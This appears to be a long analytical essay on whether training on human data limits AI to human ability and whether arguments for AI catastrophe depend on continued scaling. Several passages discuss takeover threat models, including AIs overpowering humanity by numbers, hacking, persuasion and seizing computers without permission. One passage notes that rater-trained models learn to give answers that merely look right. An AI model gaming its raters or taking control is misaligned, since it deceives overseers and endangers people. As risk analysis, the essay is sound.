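A shortage of text would slow models down at whatever level they had reached by then, which need not be the human level.

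### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that a model in pretraining has a harder task than the people who wrote the text. One of his examples is a list of numbers with their prime factors. A person can write such a list by choosing two primes, p and q, and multiplying them to get N, but if N appears first, the model has to factor it to predict the rest. If p has 50 digits, a model that can't factor N has to guess them, which adds about 2.3 (ln 10) per digit to its loss, or 115 in total. A model that could factor N would have almost no loss on those digits, so training favours an ability that the writer didn't need. The same applies to a paper that reports the output of a week-long simulation, because the model has to predict the output without a week to run the simulation.

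Yudkowsky's argument shows that pretraining keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but not that any model will surpass that level. He wrote that GPT obviously would not factor large numbers. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, critics objected that a network of limited size, with limited data, may never become that good a predictor. The incentive can also be tiny. If a line that required factoring occurred once in a billion tokens, learning to factor would lower the average loss by about 0.0000001. Yudkowsky replied that he was only rebutting the claim that imitating human text can't make an AI smarter than the text, and he is right to reject that claim.

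What a model can predict also differs from what it will do. A model that can predict when a weak chess player will blunder will make the same blunder when it continues that player's game. To get better work than people produce, a developer therefore needs something besides accurate prediction.

One commenter relayed an objection by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that each token a model generates may take it further from the human text it learned to continue. If one token in a thousand contained a mistake that the model never corrected, only about one in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would be free of mistakes. This was a fair worry about the chatbots of 2023, which would claim to have captured a queen that was still on the board and continue from there. It has less force for reasoning models, which often notice a mistake and start again.

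### Stronger chess from weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this limit directly in *Transcendence*. They trained small transformers, with 50 million parameters, on records of human games from the chess site Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character of a record, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers limited the training games to players rated up to 1,000 for one model, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for a third. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, which they had calibrated on Lichess.

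The models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of about 1,500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,500 should take about 95% of the points against one rated 1,000. The model capped at 1,500 did not play better than the players it learned from.

The gains appeared only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. Near zero, it always plays the move it predicts is most likely. Suppose every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves at random, so each bad move is played 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates these players perfectly also finds the best move 40% of the time. Near zero, it finds the best move every time because that is the players' most common choice, as if they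 had voted on the move.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, at least in a simplified setting where every expert contributes equally, a perfect imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of the experts it copies, because it scores their average.

Voting helps only when people make different mistakes, so it can't supply an idea that everyone misses. In common positions, the games of players rated up to 1,500 were less varied than those of weaker players, which probably explains why the third model gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is roughly a player rated 1,500 with random errors added, but that a player rated 1,500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2,000. They stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

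A model can also outperform the people it learns from by combining their knowledge. Suppose ten specialists are each always right in one field and guess in the other nine. A model that learns from all ten and gives the most common answer can be right in every field, because the guesses are spread across many answers, which leaves the correct one as the most common. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill selection". They distinguish it from "skill denoising", the removal of errors, and "skill generalization", in which a model combines what different people know to answer questions that none of them could. They studied all three with simulated experts, so their work shows which features of the data help a model outperform its sources, but not how often commercial models do so.

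A model that only matched the best person in each field would still be far more capable than any one person. If a company ran a million copies of it, the capability premise might hold even though no model could exceed the best human in any field.

### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the standard estimate of the supply of text. They started with the public web:

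tokens = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes per page and a quarter of a token per byte, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues got a median of 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then adjusted this because only 10 to 40% of the text is good enough to use once duplicates are removed, but training on the same text several times can help as much as having three to five times more of it. The adjusted estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

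The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 330 trillion in four years, so the median estimate for when training would use up the stock of human-written text was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

Companies rarely publish the size of their training sets now, but compute gives a rough estimate. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, and one the size of Grok 4's needs about 41 trillion. Using the whole stock of 300 trillion would take nearly 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over 50 times as much compute as Grok 4. Many developers train smaller models on much more text than this ratio implies, because small models are cheaper to run, and that uses up the stock sooner. It still seems unlikely that the total amount of text limited the models of 2026, although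 the best text may have run short earlier.

For a model of unlimited size trained on 300 trillion tokens, the scaling formula gives a remaining error above E of 0.036 on the original fit and 0.009 on the 2024 re-estimate, or about 15% and 6% of Chinchilla's. These figures extrapolate far beyond the tested range, but they suggest that text alone would allow much better prediction than today's models achieve.

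In 2023 Amodei put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10%. Developers can get around a shortage of text in several ways. They can train on images and video, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate to be equivalent to 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion text tokens respectively across the web, though nobody knows how much either would teach a language model. They can also repeat text and add computer code, which in one experiment the paper cites made up for losing as much as three quarters of the training text. Finally, they can have models produce their own data, which works best when there is a way to tell good data from bad.

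### Learning from results instead of people

In reinforcement learning, the score for an answer does not have to depend on what a person would have written. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human games to copy, and it found strategies that changed how people play. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, argue that this kind of learning will replace human data as the main source of progress.

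Silver and Sutton accept part of the argument that human data imposes a ceiling. They write that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, because new theorems and technologies are not in the data. Having human experts judge an AI's ideas in advance also creates what they call an "impenetrable ceiling", since the AI can't discover a strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. An AI that had learned physics from people 5,000 years ago might explain the world through spirits, and imitating those people more accurately would not correct the error.

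Their remedy is a "grounded" reward, which comes from what happens after the AI acts. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. Their best example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

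Sutton is harsher about language models when he speaks for himself. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they mimic people and have no goal, so there is no right or wrong thing for them to say. He also said that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel answered that a model trained to solve math olympiad problems does have a goal. Sutton agreed that such a model is in some way given the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is different because it is closer to planning with known rules. The consequences of actions in the world, he said, have to be learned.

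Sutton's criticism applies well to pretraining alone, but much less well to a model that has since had months of reinforcement learning, which supplies the definition of success he finds missing. By 2026 he had put more weight on another complaint. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about the company the two men have founded, he objected that a language model's weights never change while people use it, so it learns nothing from its work. He also called synthetic data "a big mistake". In support, Javed argued that human experts still have to decide which data to generate, and asked who would do it if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on holiday.

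The answer to this question is changing. A proof checker can sort valid proofs from invalid ones without an engineer, and models already do a growing share of the engineers' work at both companies. Frozen weights handicap an assistant that should learn one user's habits, but they mostly just delay progress toward superintelligence, because a company can train the next model on what the last one did. Sutton and Javed also have a commercial interest in the alternative to frozen weights, since it is their company's main idea.

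### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Unlike AlphaZero, language models are pretrained before reinforcement learning, which might therefore only bring out abilities that pretraining had already produced. The best-known case for this view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

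Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With k at 256, pass@k is closer to a measure of what the model can do at all. The trained models won at pass@1, but as k rose the untrained ones caught up and overtook them. On one mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. An invented example with two problems shows how both results can be true:

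| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Problem B, chance per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training made the model far more reliable on a problem it could already solve, but left it unable to solve another that it had solved occasionally. Yue and colleagues found that the untrained model could solve nearly all the problems the trained model could, and that it assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions. In contrast, a small model that learned from a stronger model's written reasoning did gain new abilities.

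Some of the untrained models' successes after many attempts could be lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American competition included in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit a given answer at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that training then helped for every number of attempts up to 1,024. This weakens the mathematical results, but guessing doesn't fully explain the pattern. Yue and colleagues had read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems and found that most of the successes were genuine. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where guesses hardly ever pass all the tests.

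Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a better explanation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. In standard training, a model tries each problem about eight times. If it succeeds even once, at least one of 256 attempts would probably be almost certain to succeed. More practice on that problem therefore can't raise pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, and can only narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiment, continuing from the 5th to the 20th pass through the training problems raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it lost more solvable problems than it gained. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256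 rose above the original model's on hard tests.

A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. The original model may therefore have been able to solve the problems that became "solvable", though very rarely. Much of the dispute is about whether turning a very small chance into a large one counts as a new ability.

The distinction loses most of its meaning for long tasks, because the chances of getting each step right multiply, as they do with all-or-nothing test scores. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this a "multiplicative barrier". A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a chain of 50 steps about once in 55 million attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99%, 61% of the time. Training that only makes a model more reliable at steps it already knows can therefore let it solve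 problems it would never have solved in practice.

Other work from 2026 has not settled the question. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) confirms that ordinary training can eliminate rare correct answers on the problems where repeated attempts are useful. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that in arithmetic, training changed what a model wrote but not how it represented errors internally. By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that both pass@1 and pass@256 rose in three families of models when a teacher guided them on problems at the edge of their ability before reinforcement learning. But part of that gain came from the teacher, so it is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can do alone.

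The sceptics are probably right about short training runs on small open models, which these papers mostly study. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the opposing camp holds that models find genuinely new solutions when given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time. The largest companies train for far longer, but publish too little for outsiders to run the comparison.

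Even if the sceptics are right that a pretrained model limits the model trained from it, that would not show that human ability is the limit. A program that plays random moves in Go has some chance of playing any game, including a perfect one, so in this sense AlphaZero's training also only made likely what was already possible. A company can also train a new model on the rare successes of an earlier one, so that the new model starts from a higher level.

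### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether models are limited to human ability, because no human text contains the answers. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own by July 2026, including work on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* covers later results from an early version of Astra. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that there had been no progress on the main question in each case for at least a decade, and that each solution cost less than $2,000 in tokens.

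The autumn results were much larger. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof and a computer-checked version. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. People had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponentially long to solve. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Claude found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians' most famous open problem.

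To put these results in context, the LessWrong writer djbinder reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that 32 of the 100 open problems mathematicians discuss most were resolved in the six months to early December, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

In mathematics, then, both claims about the level of ability are false. Models went further than the best people in the world had in decades of work on these problems. The ideas were evidently within human reach, since researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). But even if the models only recombined human techniques, people also make most of their discoveries by recombining what they know, and a limit that allows this much recombination no longer rules out anything important.

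djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the models succeed mostly by trying a huge number of cases. If they did, they should be unusually good at finding counterexamples, because a single one is enough to disprove a conjecture.

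Failed attempts are a better reason for caution. Willison noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve, and a writer at the newsletter Understanding AI guessed in August that at most 1 to 5% of attempts had worked. If every attempt cost $2,000, each solved problem would have cost between $40,000 and $200,000. A low success rate matters to anyone who needs a particular problem solved, but one clear success is enough to show that training on human data does not limit models to human ability. The December count also suggests that the success rate on famous problems has since become much higher.

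These results don't show which part of training was responsible, because pretraining improved sharply in 2026 while companies were also expanding reinforcement learning. The proofs therefore can't settle the pass@k dispute, but they are evidence against the view that the whole training process limits models to human ability.

### Where nothing checks the answer quickly

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof in far less time than it takes to find one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that in other subjects the reward need not be perfect, but must be reliable enough that a model pursuing it gets better at the real task. Rewards can be unreliable even in mathematics, for example when a program marks a correct answer wrong because of its format. There is no program that can mark a business strategy or a research plan in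 this way.

A model can instead learn from human ratings of its work. Recognising good work is often easier than producing it, just as someone who couldn't write a great joke can still laugh at one. A model trained this way can therefore surpass its raters, so Silver and Sutton's "impenetrable ceiling" overstates a real problem. Once raters can no longer tell which answer is better, the model learns to give answers that look right to them, which may make those answers less likely to be right.

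Real-world results are a better guide but arrive slowly. AlphaProof learned from 100 million proofs. If each attempt at a task took a year to produce a result and a company ran a thousand at once, 100 million attempts would take 100,000 years. A learner as efficient as a person would need far fewer attempts, but current methods are not close to that. Simulations are faster, and the host of the Sequoia interview pointed out that newer self-driving car companies had trained largely in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to keep correcting the simulators to match real roads.

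Skills learned from checkable work may also transfer to work that can't be checked. Models remain weak on METR's tests of judgment, but their improvement over the past year is some evidence of this transfer, though developers may have trained them on similar work with human graders. Nobody has shown that the transfer is enough for models to surpass the best people in fields where superhuman performance can't be confirmed.

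The abilities that would matter in a conflict with humanity also differ in how quickly success can be checked. Hacking has a quick check, because an intruder either gains access or doesn't. Much of AI research has one too, such as a lower loss or a faster program, but the choice of research direction does not. Persuasion falls in between, since a company can measure within minutes whether someone clicked or paid, but not whether it has permanently changed their politics. A ceiling at human ability is most plausible for long-range strategy. There is no such check for a plan to take control of a country, and perhaps no second attempt, so a model would have to rely on human history, simulations and what it had learned from smaller tasks.

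## Whether the case for catastrophe depends on continued scaling

Even if training on human data doesn't hold models to human ability, developers could run short of electricity, chips or money, or find that more computing power no longer buys much. How far this would weaken the case for catastrophe depends on which part of the case scaling supports. Four claims could depend on it:

1. It is possible to build AI that could overpower humanity.
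2. Somebody will build it soon.
3. They will build it with known methods, which today means very large neural networks trained on human data and then by reinforcement learning.
4. Alignment research on today's models will apply to it.

Every argument for catastrophe depends on such AI being possible, but none relies on scaling to show that it is. Good claimed in 1965 that it was possible, and Carlsmith's comparison of neurons with processors would hold even if nobody trained a larger model. The claim about alignment research is a reason for hope, so catastrophe is more likely if the claim is false.

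The table shows which of the other three claims each argument depends on. It includes arguments from Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects superintelligence to come from a new, brain-like method, and Scott Alexander, who argues that a new method might not take long to arrive.

| Argument | Soon | Known methods | Today's alignment research applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: superintelligence built with anything like present understanding would kill everyone | No | No | No |
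| Byrnes: a brain-like method will lead suddenly to superintelligence | No | No | No |
| Karnofsky: AIs could defeat humanity by numbers | No | No, but training must cost far more than running | No |
| Alexander: needing a new method is no reason to relax | Yes | No | No |
| AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amodei: slow down so that people can keep understanding and controlling AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

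If scaling failed, only the last two arguments, which rely most on measurements of current models, would clearly lose a premise. So someone whose worry began with those measurements would have more reason to reconsider than someone who was already worried in 2010.

### Superintelligence by any method

Yudkowsky and Soares write that their warning is about superintelligence, not language models in particular. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that they discuss language models because these are what currently works, and because studying them shows how little anyone understands the minds that companies are growing. They aren't sure that language models are the shortest path to superintelligence. Researchers have already overcome some old limits, such as the inability to reason in long chains, and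 may find an entirely different design. The website's short answer to whether data, electricity or funding will run out first is "Probably not."

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* also declines to give a date. It points out that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 without knowing that the first one was six years away. Forecasts of AI have been too unstable to rely on. In 2021, users of the prediction site Metaculus expected "truly general AI" in 2049, but two years later they expected it in 2033. MIRI is a little more specific in *The Problem*, saying that its staff would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

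It is reasonable to act without knowing when superintelligence will arrive, but how urgently to act still depends on a rough estimate. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but warned the United States years later, within months of the discovery that uranium atoms can be split. Evidence that a method works makes a warning more urgent, and for AI most of that evidence comes from language models.

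Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion also depends in one respect on the method used to build superintelligence. Lawfare quotes their book's central claim, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. They include this condition because developers can't read a trained network's goals or choose them directly. The claim doesn't cover a method whose results people understood well. Their argument therefore doesn't require continued scaling, but it does require that whatever replaces scaling be about as opaque.

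### A small project with a new method

Byrnes thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. His main evidence that something better exists is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, repeated in about a hundred million similar units. Nobody knows how it works, but the instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets.

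He makes several guesses about what will happen once somebody works the method out:

- Training a human-level system will take about one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022.
- Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take somewhere between zero and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with AI 2027, which by his reading puts the same step at millions.
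- On the calendar, that step will last two years at most, and a single training run might cover all of it.

Byrnes's account resembles the older story of seed AI, but without a program that rewrites itself. In Bostrom's terms, progress is fast because recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) is low, even without an increase in optimization power (the effort applied to improving it). Byrnes thinks an AI good enough to transform AI research would already be good at everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short process.

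The usual objection to a sudden jump is that weaker versions should come first. Byrnes replies that language models became useful early because they imitate people, whereas a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. He expects language models to be better at everything it can do until it has come most of the way to human understanding, and he sees no reason for it to stop there. This explains why people might not notice the method in time, but not why so little research would remain to be done. He mostly infers that from his belief that intelligence has a fairly simple core.

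Readers of Byrnes's essay challenged that belief. One pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another estimated that the brain has 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would take up 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. Byrnes would say that a good algorithm needs far less memory than a copy of the brain. That may be true, but he can't show it without the algorithm.

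He did not accept the objection that someone would have found such a method by now, arguing that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did, and that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence against his claim that language models have a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. His prediction that they will remain research tools, in the same category as a search engine, looks much weaker than it did in 2025. But his other test is whether an AI can start a company and build it up to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help, and proving theorems is little evidence that it can.

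If Byrnes is right, a failure of scaling would not be reassuring. He expects that tens of thousands of groups could train the new kind of AI, so governments would gain little by monitoring every large data centre. Alignment would be much harder than for language models, and people would have had almost no practice at it.

### How long a new method might take

Alexander makes the more moderate case in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and asks how long the next big idea will take. His rule is Lindy's Law, which holds that something that has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. If the most recent idea of a certain size is a years old, his figures fit the formula

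P(another within t years) = t / (a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 50% chance of an advance that large within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. Even people who think AGI needs an advance as large as deep learning should therefore see a 25% chance of one by the early 2030s. He expects the wait to be shorter, because there are more AI researchers than ever and AIs are beginning to help them.

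He also doubts that a new method would take long to mature. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and next time they will already have the chips. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out the proposals they already have, then progress at the old rate from the point where language models stopped.

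Lindy's Law is a guess to use when nothing else is known, and its answer depends on which past advances count. Alexander's list of landmarks ends with chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, which would give an even chance of another advance within two years. Neural networks date from the 1950s, so something equally fundamental might be 70 years away. The formula also gives the chance of some advance of a given size, which may not be the one AGI requires. If the next one has an even chance of being enough, a 25% chance becomes 12.5%. That is still too high to ignore, and it supports Alexander's main point that "we need a new paradigm" does not imply "we have decades".

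Investors are already funding the search for methods beyond scaling. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article on the AI news site Transformer, David Silver has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning without human data. AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun, has raised a similar sum to build "world models", which predict the consequences of actions. Together with World Labs, Odyssey and Unreasonable Labs, these companies have raised about $3.3 billion, a large sum for unproven ideas but only about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a month.

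The large AI companies are also looking for new ideas. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer architecture, to study new designs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

### What would be lost without scaling

The opposing view is that without scaling there is little reason to expect dangerous AI in the next decade or two. One reader told Byrnes that the success of language models is the only reason people have such short timelines. On this view, neuroscience is an old field that has not found the brain's algorithm, so if language models stalled, relief would be the right response.

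Another reader answered that computing power alone gives some reason for concern. A training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the computation of a human lifetime by one estimate, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. Thousands of groups will be able to afford experiments of that size. The reader thought this should not by itself raise anyone's probability of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

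The claim that dangerous AI will come soon depends much more on continued scaling than the claim that it will come eventually. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that scaling leads to dangerous AI by 2035, and a 25% chance that another method gets there by then if scaling doesn't. The total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%, and learning that scaling has failed would cut it to 25%. For 2100, if the chance for scaling is still 60% but the chance for other methods is 80%, the same news would only cut the total from 92% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but most people's would follow the same pattern.

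#### Sutskever's "age of research"

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that the era of scaling, which he had done as much as anyone to start, was ending. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies, in his view, liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. He didn't believe that increasing scale a hundredfold would transform everything, and he expected current methods to improve for a while and then "peter out".

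Sutskever argues that models generalize far worse than people. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. He says companies make the problem worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, so he concludes that people have a better way of learning that AI researchers haven't found yet.

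He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This makes his view harder to test. His claim about a hundredfold increase can be tested, but training compute growing fivefold a year takes almost three years to grow a hundredfold. So far the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster a few months after he spoke, and models went on to solve famous problems that nobody could have trained them on. But they are still weak at work that needs judgment, as his comparison with the two students would suggest.

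Sutskever's claim that scaling is not enough gives little reason to relax about AI risk. He told Patel that an AI able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. Finding the idea needed to build one may not take much computing power. The experiments in the work that introduced the transformer each used no more than 64 chips from 2017. Patel suggested that copies of such a learner could each learn a different job and pool what they learned, so that one model could do every job in the economy without improving its own software. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible in that case, and said that the whole problem with AI is its power. He has a commercial interest in claiming that scaling is not enough, since his company has raised $3 billion to try another approach.

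#### Ord on reinforcement learning

Toby Ord's doubts about scaling concern its cost. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models and found that a performance gain requiring 100 times more computing power when the model answers questions typically requires 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases at first because they started with so little reinforcement learning. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, making it 100 times larger only about doubles the total cost of training the model, but a second 100-fold increase multiplies that cost by about 50.

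Ord concludes that most further gains from this kind of training will have to come from running models for longer on each question, which makes every answer more expensive. That would slow progress and reduce the number of copies a company could run.

Ord's ratio describes the methods of a particular time, much as the early scaling laws did before Chinchilla. Sutskever mentions one possible improvement, a value function, which estimates partway through a task whether the attempt is going well, so that a model could learn from a bad decision without waiting for a score at the end. Pretraining has also revived since Ord wrote. But nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio has improved, and his basic point, that the cheap increases come first, is probably right. Ord doesn't think this settles the matter. He has since studied the mathematics of AI research done by AI, and writes on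 LessWrong that this feedback loop might produce an intelligence explosion under certain conditions.

#### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a reassuring conclusion for different reasons in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to change how they work and are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also think the debate focuses too much on intelligence and too little on power, which people can decide not to give to AI.

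Narayanan and Kapoor's argument hardly depends on whether scaling continues. They could accept every trend line in METR's reports and still expect slow change, because they dispute the step from what an AI can do to what it controls. The modest effects of AI on GDP so far support their point about adoption well. That point applies much less to AI companies, which give new models to their own researchers at once. Nor would an AI that took control of computers without permission have to wait for anyone to adopt it. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to fears of a gradual loss of control, which requires people to hand over power, than to fears of a sudden takeover.

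### Power, chips and money

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. Such a run would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's training. If compute kept growing at the current rate of fivefold a year from mid-2025, developers would reach that size in early 2029, slightly sooner than the physical limits Epoch AI foresaw would allow.

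Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, but growing chip sales (2.5-fold) and longer training runs (1.4-fold) together account for only 3.5-fold growth. To make up the difference, the largest run must use its chips more efficiently or increase its share of the world's chips about 1.4-fold each year. Once runs stop getting longer, around 2027, that efficiency or share has to double each year. No company can double its share of the world's chips every year for long. When the share stops rising, growth in training compute falls to 2.5-fold a year unless chip production speeds up.

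Financial limits suggest a similar date. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. If that kept growing fourfold annually, it would reach $160 billion a year in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion in late 2029, which is more than 8% of the US economy. Revenue might support spending of $160 billion a year and perhaps $640 billion.

This suggests that scaling will slow markedly around 2028 or 2029 unless AI has begun to expand the economy, or the supply of chips, much faster than today. It does not imply that scaling will stop.

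### If compute growth halves in 2028

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what such a slowdown would do to METR's time horizons. They use the same growth equation as the models of automated research, but assume that progress in algorithms depends only on the computing power available for experiments. If compute grows at rate g, algorithms then settle at a growth rate of r × g, and

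growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × g

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. A slowdown in compute affects the horizon twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. If γ and r stay constant, halving g halves the growth of the horizon.

To check that γ is roughly constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. The fit improved when they adjusted for some models having too little data for their size. They don't regard evidence from two families as decisive.

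They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. This moved the projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and delayed the date for 80% success by seven years.

Those delays are already out of date, because horizons have grown much faster than the seven-month doubling time on which they are based. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, models reach a one-month horizon in July 2027, before the slowdown begins. The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and halves compute growth, from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year, in January 2028:

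| Milestone | No slowdown | Growth halves in 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year horizon, 50% success | July 2028 | February 2029 | 7 months |
| One-year horizon, 80% success | April 2029 | July 2030 | 15 months |
| Ten-year horizon, 50% success | July 2029 | February 2031 | 19 months |
| One-year horizon, 50% success, if horizons double every 7 months from now on | March 2030 | May 2032 | 26 months |

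In the table, the slowdown doubles whatever waiting time is left when it starts. It therefore delays distant milestones most, and a slowdown that began after AI had automated most research would cause very little delay.

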